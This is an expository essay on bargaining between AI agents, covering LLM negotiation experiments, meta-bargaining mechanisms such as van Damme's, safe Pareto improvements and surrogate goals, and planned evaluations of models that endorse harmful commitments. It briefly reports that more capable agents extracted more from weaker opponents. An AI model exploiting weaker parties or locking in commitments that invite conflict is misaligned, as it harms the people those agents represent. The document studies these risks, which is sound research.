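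Greater capability alone doesn't seem to make AI agents bargain more fairly. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports on more than 5,000 negotiation games with over 30 models. More capable agents reached more efficient outcomes, but they also extracted more from weaker opponents. This gives reason to doubt that smarter agents will all settle on one fair rule, although it doesn't show what two equally capable agents would do.

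### Negotiating over rules

In most of these experiments, agents negotiate under rules that a researcher chose. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) found that changing the rules of exchange, while keeping the same agents and payoffs, shifted outcomes about as much as large differences between model families did. Agents that understood this would have a lot to gain from influencing the rules.

Some systems already let agents agree on how to interact. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes Agora, in which agents negotiate documents that specify the format and meaning of their messages. The *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025) describes a similar system, in which one agent proposes a communication protocol and the other decides whether to accept it. Agreeing on a protocol in these systems is mostly a pure coordination problem, like the earlier choice between two message formats,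 because the protocol does not determine who gets the larger share.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents in a public goods game choose between a group that allows sanctions and one that doesn't, and this choice of institution affects payoffs. But no agent needs another's consent to choose, so they can't deadlock.

*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) came closer to testing bargaining over rules. Ten open-source models proposed rules for dilemmas in AI governance, argued for them and voted. In groups that included all ten, 30 of 120 rounds ended without a winner. Agents in these mixed groups also tended to vote for their own proposals less often than agents in groups of identical models did. Llama 2, for example, voted for its own proposal 87% of the time among its own copies, while no model in the mixed groups exceeded 44%. This is weak evidence that diversity makes agents more accommodating,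 because of how the game was scored. An agent earned 10 points if its proposal won, whatever the proposal said, and agents earned 5 points each for a tied or undecided vote. They were therefore competing over whose proposal won, and had little reason to avoid deadlock.

Agents can also negotiate when a researcher has given them different ethical starting points. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) reports that confrontation moved such agents towards compromise when they debated how to allocate scarce resources, including nursing and intensive care. But they were negotiating an outcome, and a compromise on one allocation does not commit them to a rule for the next.

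AI agents may fail to reach a deal even when they don't disagree about fairness. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, play all three representatives in 60 games that required unanimity. One representative always asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, and the proposer had access to the payoffs and the voting rule, yet only 6 games ended in a mutually beneficial agreement. When Ali also showed the proposer how many groups would gain under each plan, the number rose to 31. At least some failures between AI agents are therefore mistakes, though a researcher who saw only the vetoes could attribute them to a clash of principles.

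Nobody appears to have run an experiment that tests the regress directly. In such an experiment, models from different developers would bargain from known and unequal positions over the rule for dividing the gains, and would suffer a real loss if they failed to agree on one. Researchers also haven't measured whether models stick to a principle they endorsed before knowing their position once they learn that it puts them at a disadvantage, or whether models that reason better endorse more similar principles.

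### Tests for reasoning that rules out safe Pareto improvements

Agents that disagree about fairness might still accept a safe Pareto improvement, because it doesn't require them to agree on a fair split, but they can only do so if they haven't already made commitments that rule it out. For example, two AI systems might each commit a successor to demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done.

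In 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works to prevent severe conflict between AI systems, set out plans to test current models for this sort of conduct and reasoning. A model fails if it endorses a commitment that might rule out a safe Pareto improvement, even at a user's request. It also fails if it doesn't suggest a safe Pareto improvement where one is clearly advisable, or if it commits itself in a high-stakes case without seeking relevant information that it had the time and tools to find.

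Other tests check whether a model understands safe Pareto improvements. A model might misidentify them even after reading a definition, reject one because of a clear mistake about the other side's incentives, or treat questions that divide experts as settled. The Center does not count declining for a legitimate reason as a failure, which is sensible because whether an agent should accept a safe Pareto improvement depends partly on what it believes about the other side.

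The findings so far are anecdotal, and the Center's agenda gives no failure rate for any model. The Center reports that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial context, though they can help with some tasks. It expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is unsure how well results from current models will apply to later ones. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) proposes a workflow and gives a rough account of which failures are unambiguous.

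## Games in which the players choose the bargaining solution

Agents with different ideas of fairness could submit both ideas to a fixed procedure and accept its outcome. Economists have studied this as meta-bargaining, a game in which each player proposes a bargaining solution. The earlier game of naming rules was a crude version, because a mismatch left both agents with nothing. In the economists' games, a mismatch leads to a further calculation that usually produces a deal.

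### Van Damme's shrinking set

The first of these games comes from van Damme's *The Nash Bargaining Solution Is Optimal* (1986). Each of two players may name any bargaining solution that meets four axioms. Three are efficiency, symmetry and indifference to the units of utility, which the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both satisfy. The fourth, risk sensitivity, requires that a player never be worse off because its opponent becomes more risk-averse. In the tariff example, a risk-neutral candidate country would keep a tariff of 1/2 under either solution. Because the candidate is risk-averse, the tariff is lower under both, which benefits the European Union.

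Many solutions besides these two meet all four axioms. Van Damme proves that the outcomes they select in any one problem form an unbroken stretch of the Pareto frontier. In the two-rule example, agents that accept all four axioms can therefore still defend any efficient outcome between the Nash solution, (5, 10), and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, about (6.67, 6.67).

Each player demands the payoff that its own solution would give it. If the demands are compatible, the players get them. Otherwise, the procedure removes every outcome that gives a player more than it demanded, and each player applies its solution again to the smaller set.

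Suppose agent 1 names Kalai-Smorodinsky and agent 2 names Nash. Their demands of 6.67 and 10 cannot both be met, so the procedure removes every outcome that gives agent 1 more than 6.67. Agent 2's demand removes nothing, because no outcome gives agent 2 more than 10. Agent 1's best possible payoff is now 6.67 and agent 2's is still 10. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives both agents the same fraction of these maximums, so agent 2 must get 1.5 times as much as agent 1. The efficient outcome with that ratio is about (5.71, 8.57), and agent 1 now demands 5.71.

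| Round | Agent 1's best possible payoff | Agent 1's demand (Kalai-Smorodinsky) | Agent 2's demand (Nash) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.67 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.67 | 5.71 | 10 |
| 3 | 5.71 | 5.33 | 10 |
| 4 | 5.33 | 5.16 | 10 |

The amount by which agent 1's demand exceeds 5 shrinks by slightly more than half each time. In the limit the agents reach (5, 10), the outcome agent 2 wanted from the start.

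### Why the Nash demand never has to move

When agent 2 gets 10, agent 1 can get at most 5. If agent 1's demand clashes with agent 2's, it must therefore be above 5, and cutting the set at that demand leaves (5, 10) in it. Under Nash's fourth axiom, removing only rejected outcomes doesn't change the solution. The Nash solution of the smaller set is therefore still (5, 10), agent 2 demands 10 again, and the same reasoning applies in every later round. Agent 1 can't get more than 5 by naming another admissible rule, because agent 2 will never demand less than 10.

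The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution lacks this protection because it depends on the best payoff each agent could get. Each cut lowers agent 1's best possible payoff and therefore its demand, which leads to the next cut.

The payoffs in the game of naming rules now look like this.

| | Agent 2: Kalai-Smorodinsky | Agent 2: Nash |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: Kalai-Smorodinsky** | 6.67, 6.67 | 5, 10 |
| **Agent 1: Nash** | 5, 6.67 | 5, 10 |

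Agent 2 does best by naming Nash whatever agent 1 names, and agent 1 then gets 5 whichever rule it names. This resolves the deadlock, but entirely in agent 2's favor. Van Damme proves that only the Nash solution is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem. If both players name it, neither can gain by naming another admissible solution. Kalai-Smorodinsky is not an equilibrium in the example, because agent 2 would gain by switching to Nash.

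A supporter of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule could object that the procedure begs the question, because it favors rules that satisfy Nash's fourth axiom, which Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected. Van Damme's partial answer is that a much weaker axiom, recursivity, can replace it. This makes the case for Nash less dependent on a disputed principle, but a supporter of Kalai-Smorodinsky still has no reason to accept a procedure that repeatedly lowers an agent's maximum and then gives the agent less because its maximum is lower.

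The restriction to four axioms also helps the procedure reach a deal. A weighted Nash solution that maximises u₁² × u₂ instead of u₁ × u₂ selects (6.67, 6.67) in the example, as Kalai-Smorodinsky does, but it satisfies Nash's fourth axiom. If agent 1 could name this rule, its demand would stay at 6.67 and agent 2's would stay at 10, and the procedure would run forever without a deal. The symmetry axiom excludes such rules. An agent that thinks it deserves extra weight, perhaps because it represents more people, would have to drop that claim before the game began.

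### Repairs and rivals

*A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) removes the entry requirement. Any number of players may each name any bargaining solution, and the game still supports the Nash solution. This ends the dispute over which rules are admissible, but it gives agent 1 no new reason to take part, because agent 1 can see from the theorem that the game leads to the Nash solution.

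The bottom left cell of the table shows another flaw. If each agent names the rule that favours the other, their demands of 5 and 6.67 are compatible and they end up at (5, 6.67), well inside the frontier. *A note on van Damme's mechanism* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1999) shows that van Damme's mechanism is not Pareto-optimal, and proposes a modified version that leads to the same conclusions and has some further desirable properties. Agents in equilibrium wouldn't land in that cell, but the flaw still matters because the agents in the Scheduling Game failed by being out of equilibrium, and a mechanism for agents like those should work when they misjudge each other.

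The economist Youngsub Chun changed van Damme's mechanism in a different way and got a different winner. In Chun's version, only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is optimal in van Damme's sense. This version is also not Pareto-optimal, but Naeve-Steinweg's *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* (2002) fixes that without changing the winner.

An invented variant, simpler than a full mechanism, shows that a small change can reverse the result. The procedure lowers both agents' maximums gradually and by the same percentage, instead of cutting each agent's payoffs at its own demand, and stops as soon as the demands are compatible. Kalai-Smorodinsky depends on the ratio of the two maximums, which doesn't change, so agent 1 keeps demanding 6.67. Agent 2's Nash demand falls as the ceiling on its payoff drops from 10 to 9 to 8, and the demands become compatible at 6.67 without any concession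 from agent 1.

Other mechanisms support different solutions. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* includes a further modification of Chun's mechanism that supports only the egalitarian solution, which gives both parties equal gains. This solution depends on the units used to measure each party's utility, so agents that accepted the mechanism would then have to agree on units.

In *The Averaging Mechanism* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997), each agent's best move, whatever the other does, is to name its dictatorial solution, the rule that gives it as much as possible. The result is the discrete Raiffa solution, another standard compromise. In the example, it starts by averaging the two extremes (10, 0) and (0, 10) to get (5, 5). From there, agent 1's best outcome is (7.5, 5) and agent 2's is (5, 10), and their average, (6.25, 7.5), is efficient. The outcome seems reasonable, but the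 agents' ideas of fairness didn't affect it, because each agent asked for as much as it could get.

*A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza, 2012; journal version 2020) takes the ideas of fairness more seriously. It analyses a procedure called Unanimous-Concession through the axioms it satisfies, and shows that the procedure produces the Nash solution when the agents start from a certain matched pair of egalitarian criteria. This approach suits sincere normative disagreement, but agents that could choose which view to report might well report a more demanding one.

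### Disputing the mechanism

The table shows what the agents would get under four procedures in the two-rule example. Like Anbarci and Yi, the second procedure raises the disagreement point, in this case to the earlier floor of (5, 6.67).

| Procedure | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut each agent's payoffs at its own demand (van Damme) | 5 | 10 |
| Raise the disagreement point and bargain again | 5.83 | 8.33 |
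| Average the dictatorial solutions (Naeve-Steinweg) | 6.25 | 7.5 |
| Lower both maximums by the same percentage | 6.67 | 6.67 |

Agent 1 prefers procedures lower on the list, and agent 2 prefers those higher up. If they must agree on a procedure and get nothing otherwise, they are again playing the game of naming rules. If the list contains only the first and last procedures, the payoffs are also the same as before. All four premises of the regress hold, and the theorems make the second one, foresight, easier to satisfy. When one solution is proven to always win under a mechanism, both parties can know in advance who will benefit from that mechanism.

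This objection counts against using any one of these mechanisms as a neutral way to settle a dispute, but it doesn't affect the theorems. Van Damme and Trockel wanted to give the Nash solution a strategic justification, and a reader can find that justification persuasive without supposing that two rivals would agree to play the game.

Small details of a procedure can decide who benefits. In *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014) describe one mechanism that leads to the Nash solution if players can't revise their claims and to Kalai-Smorodinsky if they can revise them fully. *Nash Demand Game and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution* offers two variations on the game in which players simultaneously demand shares. The first has the Nash outcome as its equilibrium. In the second, the range of solutions depends on the probability that talks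 break down, and Kalai-Smorodinsky is the most robust. Trockel's work can support either solution, since his *Unique Nash Implementation for a Class of Bargaining Solutions* includes Kalai-Smorodinsky among those it supports. Peitler, at the University of Vienna, rejects both rules as irrational in a particular sense and constructs a game that leads to relative utilitarianism, which scales each party's utility from 0 to 1 and maximises the sum.

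People do choose principles this way in practice. *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining* (Nalebuff, 2019) recounts a negotiation between Nalebuff's company and one 2,000 times its size. The larger company could buy ingredients for $5 million less, and the two sides had to divide the saving. The larger company asked for $4 million, arguing that money meant less to it, so it needed more to gain as much as the smaller company would. Nalebuff's side answered that if money meant so little, the larger company could easily give up $4 million. The larger company was appealing to equal gains, and Nalebuff's to equal sacrifices. They never settled the principle, because the larger company bought the smaller one.

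Nalebuff shows that this ambiguity affects Nash's axioms too. They give one answer if the parties measure what each gains over the disagreement point, and generally a different one if they measure what each gives up from its best possible outcome. In the two-rule example, measuring what each gives up selects the midpoint of the Pareto frontier, (7.5, 5). Agent 1 could therefore accept all of Nash's axioms and ask for more than Kalai-Smorodinsky would give it.

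More recent proposals also leave something for the parties to agree on first. In *Compromise by "Multimatum"* (2026), agent 1 offers a set of outcomes. Agent 2 must either pick one of them or reject the set and offer its own for agent 1 to pick from. Agent 2's set must be at least as large as agent 1's by a fixed measure of size. The design is attractive because an agent that makes a narrow offer lets the other make a narrow one in return. But the measure affects which offers are allowed, so agents that understood the game could argue over which measure to use.

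*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) examines how an AI system should choose between ways of making a moral decision, such as following a rule or simulating a negotiation between the people affected. In its formal model, the system picks the method with the highest expected net benefit, measured as the Nash product minus a penalty for the resources the method uses. A single designer can adopt this criterion without any regress, but two designers whose systems have to deal with each other would need to have chosen the same criterion.

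### How much is at stake

Disputes between the standard rules may be less dangerous than disputes over outcomes, because the rules often produce similar outcomes. *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) defines a distance between bargaining solutions without relying on their axioms. It finds that the Nash, Raiffa and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are strongly consistent with one another. A solution proposed by Anbarci and Bigelow in 1988 lies almost exactly on a shortest path from Nash to Kalai-Smorodinsky. The utilitarian solution and one by Perles and Maschler have problematic cases.

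This closeness makes holding out less tempting. Suppose an agent can secure a deal by giving way, and gets nothing if both sides hold out. In the Scheduling Game, holding out was worthwhile if the other side would yield with probability above one third. If the agents are choosing between the mechanisms that support Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky, agent 1 gets 5 by giving way and 6.67 by winning, so it needs to be 75% confident that agent 2 will yield. Agent 2 needs to be 67% confident that agent 1 will yield. In the tariff example, where the two rules give nearly the same outcome, each side would need to be about 93% confident.

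Two agents could still end up in conflict, but only if they were very overconfident. So moving the dispute to the choice of mechanism can reduce the danger even when it doesn't settle anything, provided that the agents propose only standard solutions. If an agent proposes its dictatorial solution, the stakes are as high as they were in the original dispute.

### Properties that everyone could accept

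The most promising reply to the objection is that parties could choose a mechanism for its general properties before they know which position they will occupy, as they could with the two rules. An agent that is equally likely to occupy either position and values the payoffs as listed expects 7.5 from van Damme's procedure, 7.08 from raising the disagreement point, 6.88 from averaging and 6.67 from lowering both maximums together. Both agents therefore rank the four procedures in the same order and choose van Damme's.

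That ranking depends on how an agent compares payoffs across positions. If an agent thinks a unit of payoff in agent 2's position is worth half a unit in agent 1's, it expects exactly 5 from all four procedures and has no reason to prefer any of them. If it thinks the unit is worth less than that, the ranking reverses. Two agents with different values could therefore disagree about mechanisms even when neither knows which position it will be in. They would also have to commit to a mechanism before learning their positions. Developers could do this by building a mechanism into their agents before any dispute arises, although a developer that expects its agents to be mostly in one position would already know which mechanism to favour.

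Some properties, such as Pareto-optimality, don't require any comparison between positions, because everyone has a reason to want them. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) argues that rational players won't agree to a mechanism if they know they might later renegotiate its result. But Naeve-Steinweg repaired both the mechanisms that support Nash and those that support Kalai-Smorodinsky, so demanding efficiency doesn't help the parties choose between the two.

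Efficiency is also harder to achieve when each side's disagreement payoff is private. The same 2022 paper observes that economists' two general solutions for bargaining with private information, one by Harsanyi and Selten and the other by Myerson, usually select inefficient outcomes. It concludes that no good solution concept yet exists for parties with private information and limited power to commit. Programs that can bind themselves may avoid the commitment problem, but reading an agent's code might not reveal what its owner would do without a deal.

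A circumstance that neither party controls might also settle which rule applies. In *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost-minimization problems*, Tatur (2024) studies societies in which people can impose outcomes that break a social norm at a cost, and asks which bargaining outcomes are easiest to sustain as a norm. Depending on the available technology, the answer can be the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of money. This could end the argument between AI agents if nature fixed their technology, but developers design the protocols through which agents negotiate, so the developers can dispute the protocols as well.

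Parties that can't agree on a single mechanism might still agree on limits. In *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, Rachmilevitch studies solutions that guarantee each player at least the smaller of its Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky payoffs. In the example, this guarantee gives the same floor of (5, 6.67). It rules out agent 1's equal-sacrifice claim to 7.5, because agent 2 would then get only 5. All four procedures in the table satisfy the guarantee, so the agents would still have to choose among them.

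## Safe Pareto improvements and the problem of choosing one

Agents can dispute a meta-bargaining mechanism because it divides the gains between them. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) leaves who gets what as undecided as before, while ensuring that no party ends up worse off. Most SPIs do this by making bargaining failure less harmful.

To state the idea exactly, suppose the parties delegate a game G to representatives, who might be officials, contractors or AI agents. Write Π(G) for the outcome the representatives would reach, which the parties may be unable to predict. A modified game G′ is an SPI on G if

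uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) for every party i, with certainty

An SPI is strict if some party also has a chance of doing better. An SPI doesn't depend on a forecast of Π(G), whereas an ordinary Pareto improvement may be better only on average, and only if somebody's forecast is right.

### The Demand Game

The standard example comes from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Their representatives, Alice and Bob, each decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Each cell gives Aliceland's payoff and then Bobbesia's.

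| | Bob: demand, army | Bob: refrain, army | Bob: demand, no army | Bob: refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Alice: refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Alice: demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Alice: refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so each side does better with an army whatever the other does. That leaves the four cells at the top left, where both countries have armies. If both representatives demand the desert, the countries go to war and each loses 3. As in the Scheduling Game, each side may demand the desert because it expects the other to back down.

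The countries can rule out the war without deciding who should have the desert. They tell both representatives not to raise an army, and to treat both demanding the desert as if it were as bad as the war.

| Choices | Payoffs in the representatives' instructions | Payoffs the countries really get | Payoffs by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only Alice demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
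| Only Bob demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Alice and Bob face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. The only difference is that when they clash, each country gets 1 instead of the −3 it would have got from war. If each demands the desert with probability 1/4, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, they clash one time in sixteen, and the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

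The false penalty is essential. If the instructions gave the real payoff of 1 for a clash, demanding would be better than refraining whatever the other side did, so both representatives would always demand and each country would get 1. That is worse for Aliceland if, by default, Bob would have backed down and left it with 2.

Each country also has to make its instruction conditional on the other's. Aliceland tells Alice to play the new game if Bobbesia has given Bob the matching instruction, and otherwise to demand with an army. If Bobbesia cheats, it faces that army and gets 0 at best. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the parties can reach any SPI this way in a Nash equilibrium of a program game, provided that default play gives each of them at least its threat point on average.

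Suppose each country is confident that the other will back down, and so expects a payoff of 2. No agreement on an outcome can give both what they expect, because the two countries' payoffs add up to at most 2 in each of the four default outcomes. Both can still accept the SPI. If Aliceland is right about Bob, it gets its 2 as before, and if both are wrong, they avoid a war. They still disagree about who will back down, but this no longer prevents a deal.

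### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on two assumptions about the representatives. First, they never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and removing such actions would not change how they play. Second, they play isomorphic games in corresponding ways. Two games are isomorphic if renaming the actions and rescaling each party's payoffs (multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant) turns one game into the other.

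Neither assumption requires the representatives to play well. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each representative owns a book with one page for every type of game and a recommended action on each page. Alice's and Bob's books may differ, and their recommendations may clash. But both turn to the same page for an isomorphic game as for the original, so they clash in the new game exactly when they would have clashed in the old one.

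The second assumption is easier to doubt, because names and stories can affect play. A representative that would hesitate to start a war might make demands freely when the war is only a number in its instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that any context that affects play belongs in the description of the game, so the assumption would not cover two games whose contexts differ in such ways. This protects the theorem, but developers would still need to find out whether their agents treat a loss stipulated in their instructions like a real one. The first assumption can also fail, for instance if the representatives can make binding commitments of their own or will meet again.

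An SPI is also safe only relative to a particular default, which here is telling the representatives to play as well as they can. Aliceland might hope to do better by publicly ordering Alice to demand with an army whatever happens. If Bob then backs down, Aliceland gets 2 for certain. The definition of an SPI doesn't remove this temptation to commit first.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is something an agent starts to care about so that threats will target it instead of what its owner really values. The idea predates the formal work on safe Pareto improvements. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post the following year.

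Suppose agent B threatens to wipe agent A's archive unless A pays. A's developer could make A care as much about a worthless file as about the archive. If deleting the file is slightly easier for B than wiping the archive, B has a reason to threaten the file instead. A would still pay about as much if it gave in, but if it refused and B carried out the threat, nobody would lose anything of value.

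This works only if A gives in to threats against the file exactly as often as it would have to threats against the archive. If A gave in less often, B would go back to threatening the archive, and if A gave in more often, B could exploit A. B must also be able to tell that A's concern for the file is genuine. Unlike the plan for Aliceland and Bobbesia, a surrogate goal requires only one side to change how its agent makes decisions.

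### When the parties prefer different SPIs

The original Demand Game has only one SPI worth considering. Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an action for both countries. It resembles demanding without an army, except that if both representatives choose it, Aliceland peacefully annexes the desert. This action makes a second SPI possible, and each country prefers a different one.

Suppose peaceful annexation is worth 2 to Aliceland and 0 to Bobbesia. Compared with war, the original SPI gives each country 4 more, while the annexation SPI gives Aliceland 5 more and Bobbesia 3 more. If the countries insist on different SPIs, their representatives play the original game and may go to war. All four premises of the regress hold: the countries rank the SPIs differently, they know why, they share no rule for choosing, and failing to agree returns them to the original game.

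Less is at stake in the choice of SPI than in the original dispute, because the choice matters only when there would otherwise have been a war. If the chance of war is 1/16, Aliceland gains 5/16 on average from one SPI and 4/16 from the other. But when war is nearly certain, the stakes are almost as high as in the original dispute.

Parties may also be unable to rank two SPIs. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a case in which one SPI mostly improves the war outcome and another mostly improves the other three outcomes. Suppose the first is worth 4 to Aliceland if there would have been a war and nothing otherwise, while the second is worth 1 if there would have been a war and 0.5 otherwise. Aliceland should prefer the first if it puts the chance of war above 1/7, and the second if below. The countries can tell that both SPIs are safe without a forecast, but they need one to choose between them.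 Bobbesia might make a different forecast, and either country could misreport its own to get the SPI it wants.

### How many SPIs there can be

The parties have more safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) to choose from when they can coordinate more closely. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider representatives who play a game with meaningless tokens and then carry out the lottery over real outcomes that the parties have assigned to the result. They prove that any SPI of this kind has the same expected payoffs as a list that gives every possible default outcome a replacement at least as good for everyone. The expected payoffs achievable with such lists fill a convex polygon, which generally contains infinitely many points.

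In the Demand Game, the countries could replace war with peaceful annexation by either side or with any lottery between the two. They could also use a lottery that gives (5, −5) with probability 3/5 and (2, 0) otherwise, which is worth 3.8 to Aliceland and −3 to Bobbesia. Bobbesia would also get −3 from the war, so this replacement is safe, but the whole gain goes to Aliceland. With the mirror-image lottery, the whole gain goes to Bobbesia.

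In the Scheduling Game, the agents can replace a missed meeting with slot 1, slot 2 or any coin toss between the two. If both have submitted stubborn programs and are certain to miss each other, they face the original bargaining problem again when they choose the replacement.

Safety excludes some attractive deals. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, the representatives might reach (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, for an average of 2 each, while a third outcome would give both parties 3. Always choosing the third outcome would be better on average for both, but it isn't safe, because a party that would have got 4 ends up with 3. No SPI achieves an average of 3 each, because (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both efficient and an SPI has to leave efficient outcomes unchanged.

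### Going along with the other side's choice

Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that the selection problem is real, but argue that a party can benefit from SPIs without solving it. The party can submit a compliant instruction, which accepts any SPI the other side demands as long as that SPI can't itself be safely improved. This condition stops the other side from imposing a wasteful SPI. They think a compliant party can expect to gain, because in many cases every SPI that meets the condition benefits everyone.

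The table covers the two SPIs from the annexation example. Its numbers are gains over war in cases where the countries would otherwise have fought. If both countries comply, they toss a fair coin to choose between the SPIs.

| | Bobbesia insists on the original SPI | Bobbesia complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland insists on the annexation SPI** | 0, 0 | 5, 3 |
| **Aliceland complies** | 4, 4 | 4.5, 3.5 |

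Either country can prevent the war by complying. The compliant country gets its less preferred SPI, but its payoff is only 1 lower than if it had gotten its own way. If both insist on their preferred SPI, they play the original game.

If both countries comply, neither has named an SPI and they could still go to war, so the instruction has to include a rule for that case, such as a coin toss. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a lesser problem, which seems right as long as both instructions contain the same rule.

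A country does better by insisting only if it is very sure that the other will comply. Let q be the probability that Bobbesia complies. Aliceland expects 5q from insisting and 4 + 0.5q from complying, so it should insist only if q is above 8/9. Bobbesia's corresponding threshold is 6/7. When the available SPIs are this similar, compliance is a good policy for both countries.

The conclusion changes if the list includes every safe lottery. If Aliceland expects Bobbesia to comply, it can demand the lottery worth 3.8 to itself and −3 to Bobbesia. No safe improvement on that lottery is possible, so a compliant Bobbesia accepts it and gains nothing. Bobbesia would lose nothing by insisting on an SPI that is better for it, and would gain if Aliceland gave in. Compliance therefore ensures that a party does no worse than under default play, but it doesn't guarantee any share of the improvement. A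 party could add a minimum share to its instruction, but then the two sides could disagree about the minimum.

The game might itself suggest which SPI to choose, as when a symmetrical game makes a symmetrical SPI stand out.

### Promises that others can check

The plan for the Demand Game works only if Bobbesia can verify that Alice treats a harmless clash as a war. That may be possible when a program with readable code makes the decision, but it is much harder when people decide in their heads. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) therefore study three kinds of SPI that rely only on promises others can check afterwards by watching what the players do.

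In disarmament, a player promises not to take certain actions. In one example, Alice and Bob are negotiating a contract, and Alice is a lawyer who can hide loopholes in the fine print. Bob protects himself by insisting on a simple contract, which is less flexible and worse for both of them. If Alice credibly gives up loopholes, Bob no longer needs the simple contract. They can still haggle over high, medium and low demands exactly as they would have done, and both get a better result in every case.

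In a token game, the players themselves make the choices. For example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway, and by default each claims the disputed part with either its navy or an announcement. Instead, they agree to each write "navy" or "announcement" on a slip of paper, reveal the slips at the same time, and carry out the lottery they agreed on in advance for that result.

| Choices | Payoffs by default | Payoffs in the token game |
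|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Navy against announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The token game turns every payoff v into 0.6v + 2, so it is isomorphic to the original and better in every cell. If both countries expect to win 5, no single agreement can satisfy them, because no outcome or lottery gives both more than 3.5. Both can still accept the token game. Without obedient representatives, a clash has to do real harm, so when both slips show "navy", the countries toss a coin and fight a real naval war half the time.

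Token games also exist in fewer situations. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that if default play between two players could lead to two different efficient payoff pairs, no token game is an SPI. Efficient payoffs can't improve for both sides, so the rescaling must leave both pairs unchanged, and a straight-line rescaling that leaves two points unchanged leaves every point unchanged. This rules out token-game SPIs for the Scheduling Game, where meetings at slot 1 and slot 2 are both efficient, and for the Demand Game.

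The third kind of promise, default remapping, has no such limit. The players can credibly reveal what they would have done, and they promise to replace particular results with better ones. If all of them can do this, an SPI exists whenever default play could end inefficiently. Programs that read each other are well suited to making such promises, and DiGiovanni and colleagues use them to build SPIs of this kind.

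### How often the parties' favourites differ

More powerful promises create more SPIs, and often more disagreement about which one to choose. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) measured this on 350,000 randomly generated two-player games with three to nine actions per player. It treated the choice of SPI as a bargaining problem whose disagreement point is the original game, and valued each SPI as if every outcome that survived the removal of dominated actions were equally likely. The table compares three kinds of SPI. The last two columns cover only the games in which the players' favourite SPIs differed, and give the average share of its largest possible gain that a player received.

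| Kind of SPI | Games with an SPI | Share with different favourites, where both could gain | Gain at the other player's favourite | Gain at the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives with changed payoffs, as in the Demand Game | 6% | 3% | 46% | 82% |
| Token game | 9% | 39% | 15% | 68% |
| Token game with payments between players | 46% | 63% | 9% | 62% |

The selection problem hardly ever arose with the kind of SPI that Oesterheld and Conitzer first proposed. It was common with token games, and even more common when the players could also pay each other, because payments let them shift the gains in either direction. Payments also made SPIs far more common, though in most of the games that had an SPI only with payments, only one player could gain.

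The fourth column in effect tests the compliant instruction, since it shows what a compliant player gets when the other demands its favourite. With plain token games, this was only 15% of the player's maximum possible gain. Such a player does better on average by holding out if it thinks the other is more than 15% likely to give way. In the Scheduling Game the threshold was one third, so when favourites differ, agents can have even more reason to hold out over the choice of SPI than they had in the original dispute. They would also have more to gain from a compromise, as the Nash solution gave each player about two thirds of its maximum.

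Random payoffs are only a rough guide to real disputes, which usually arise because interests conflict. The measurements also assume that each side knows what every SPI is worth to the other. In practice, that value depends on private beliefs about how the original game would have gone, which should make agreement harder.

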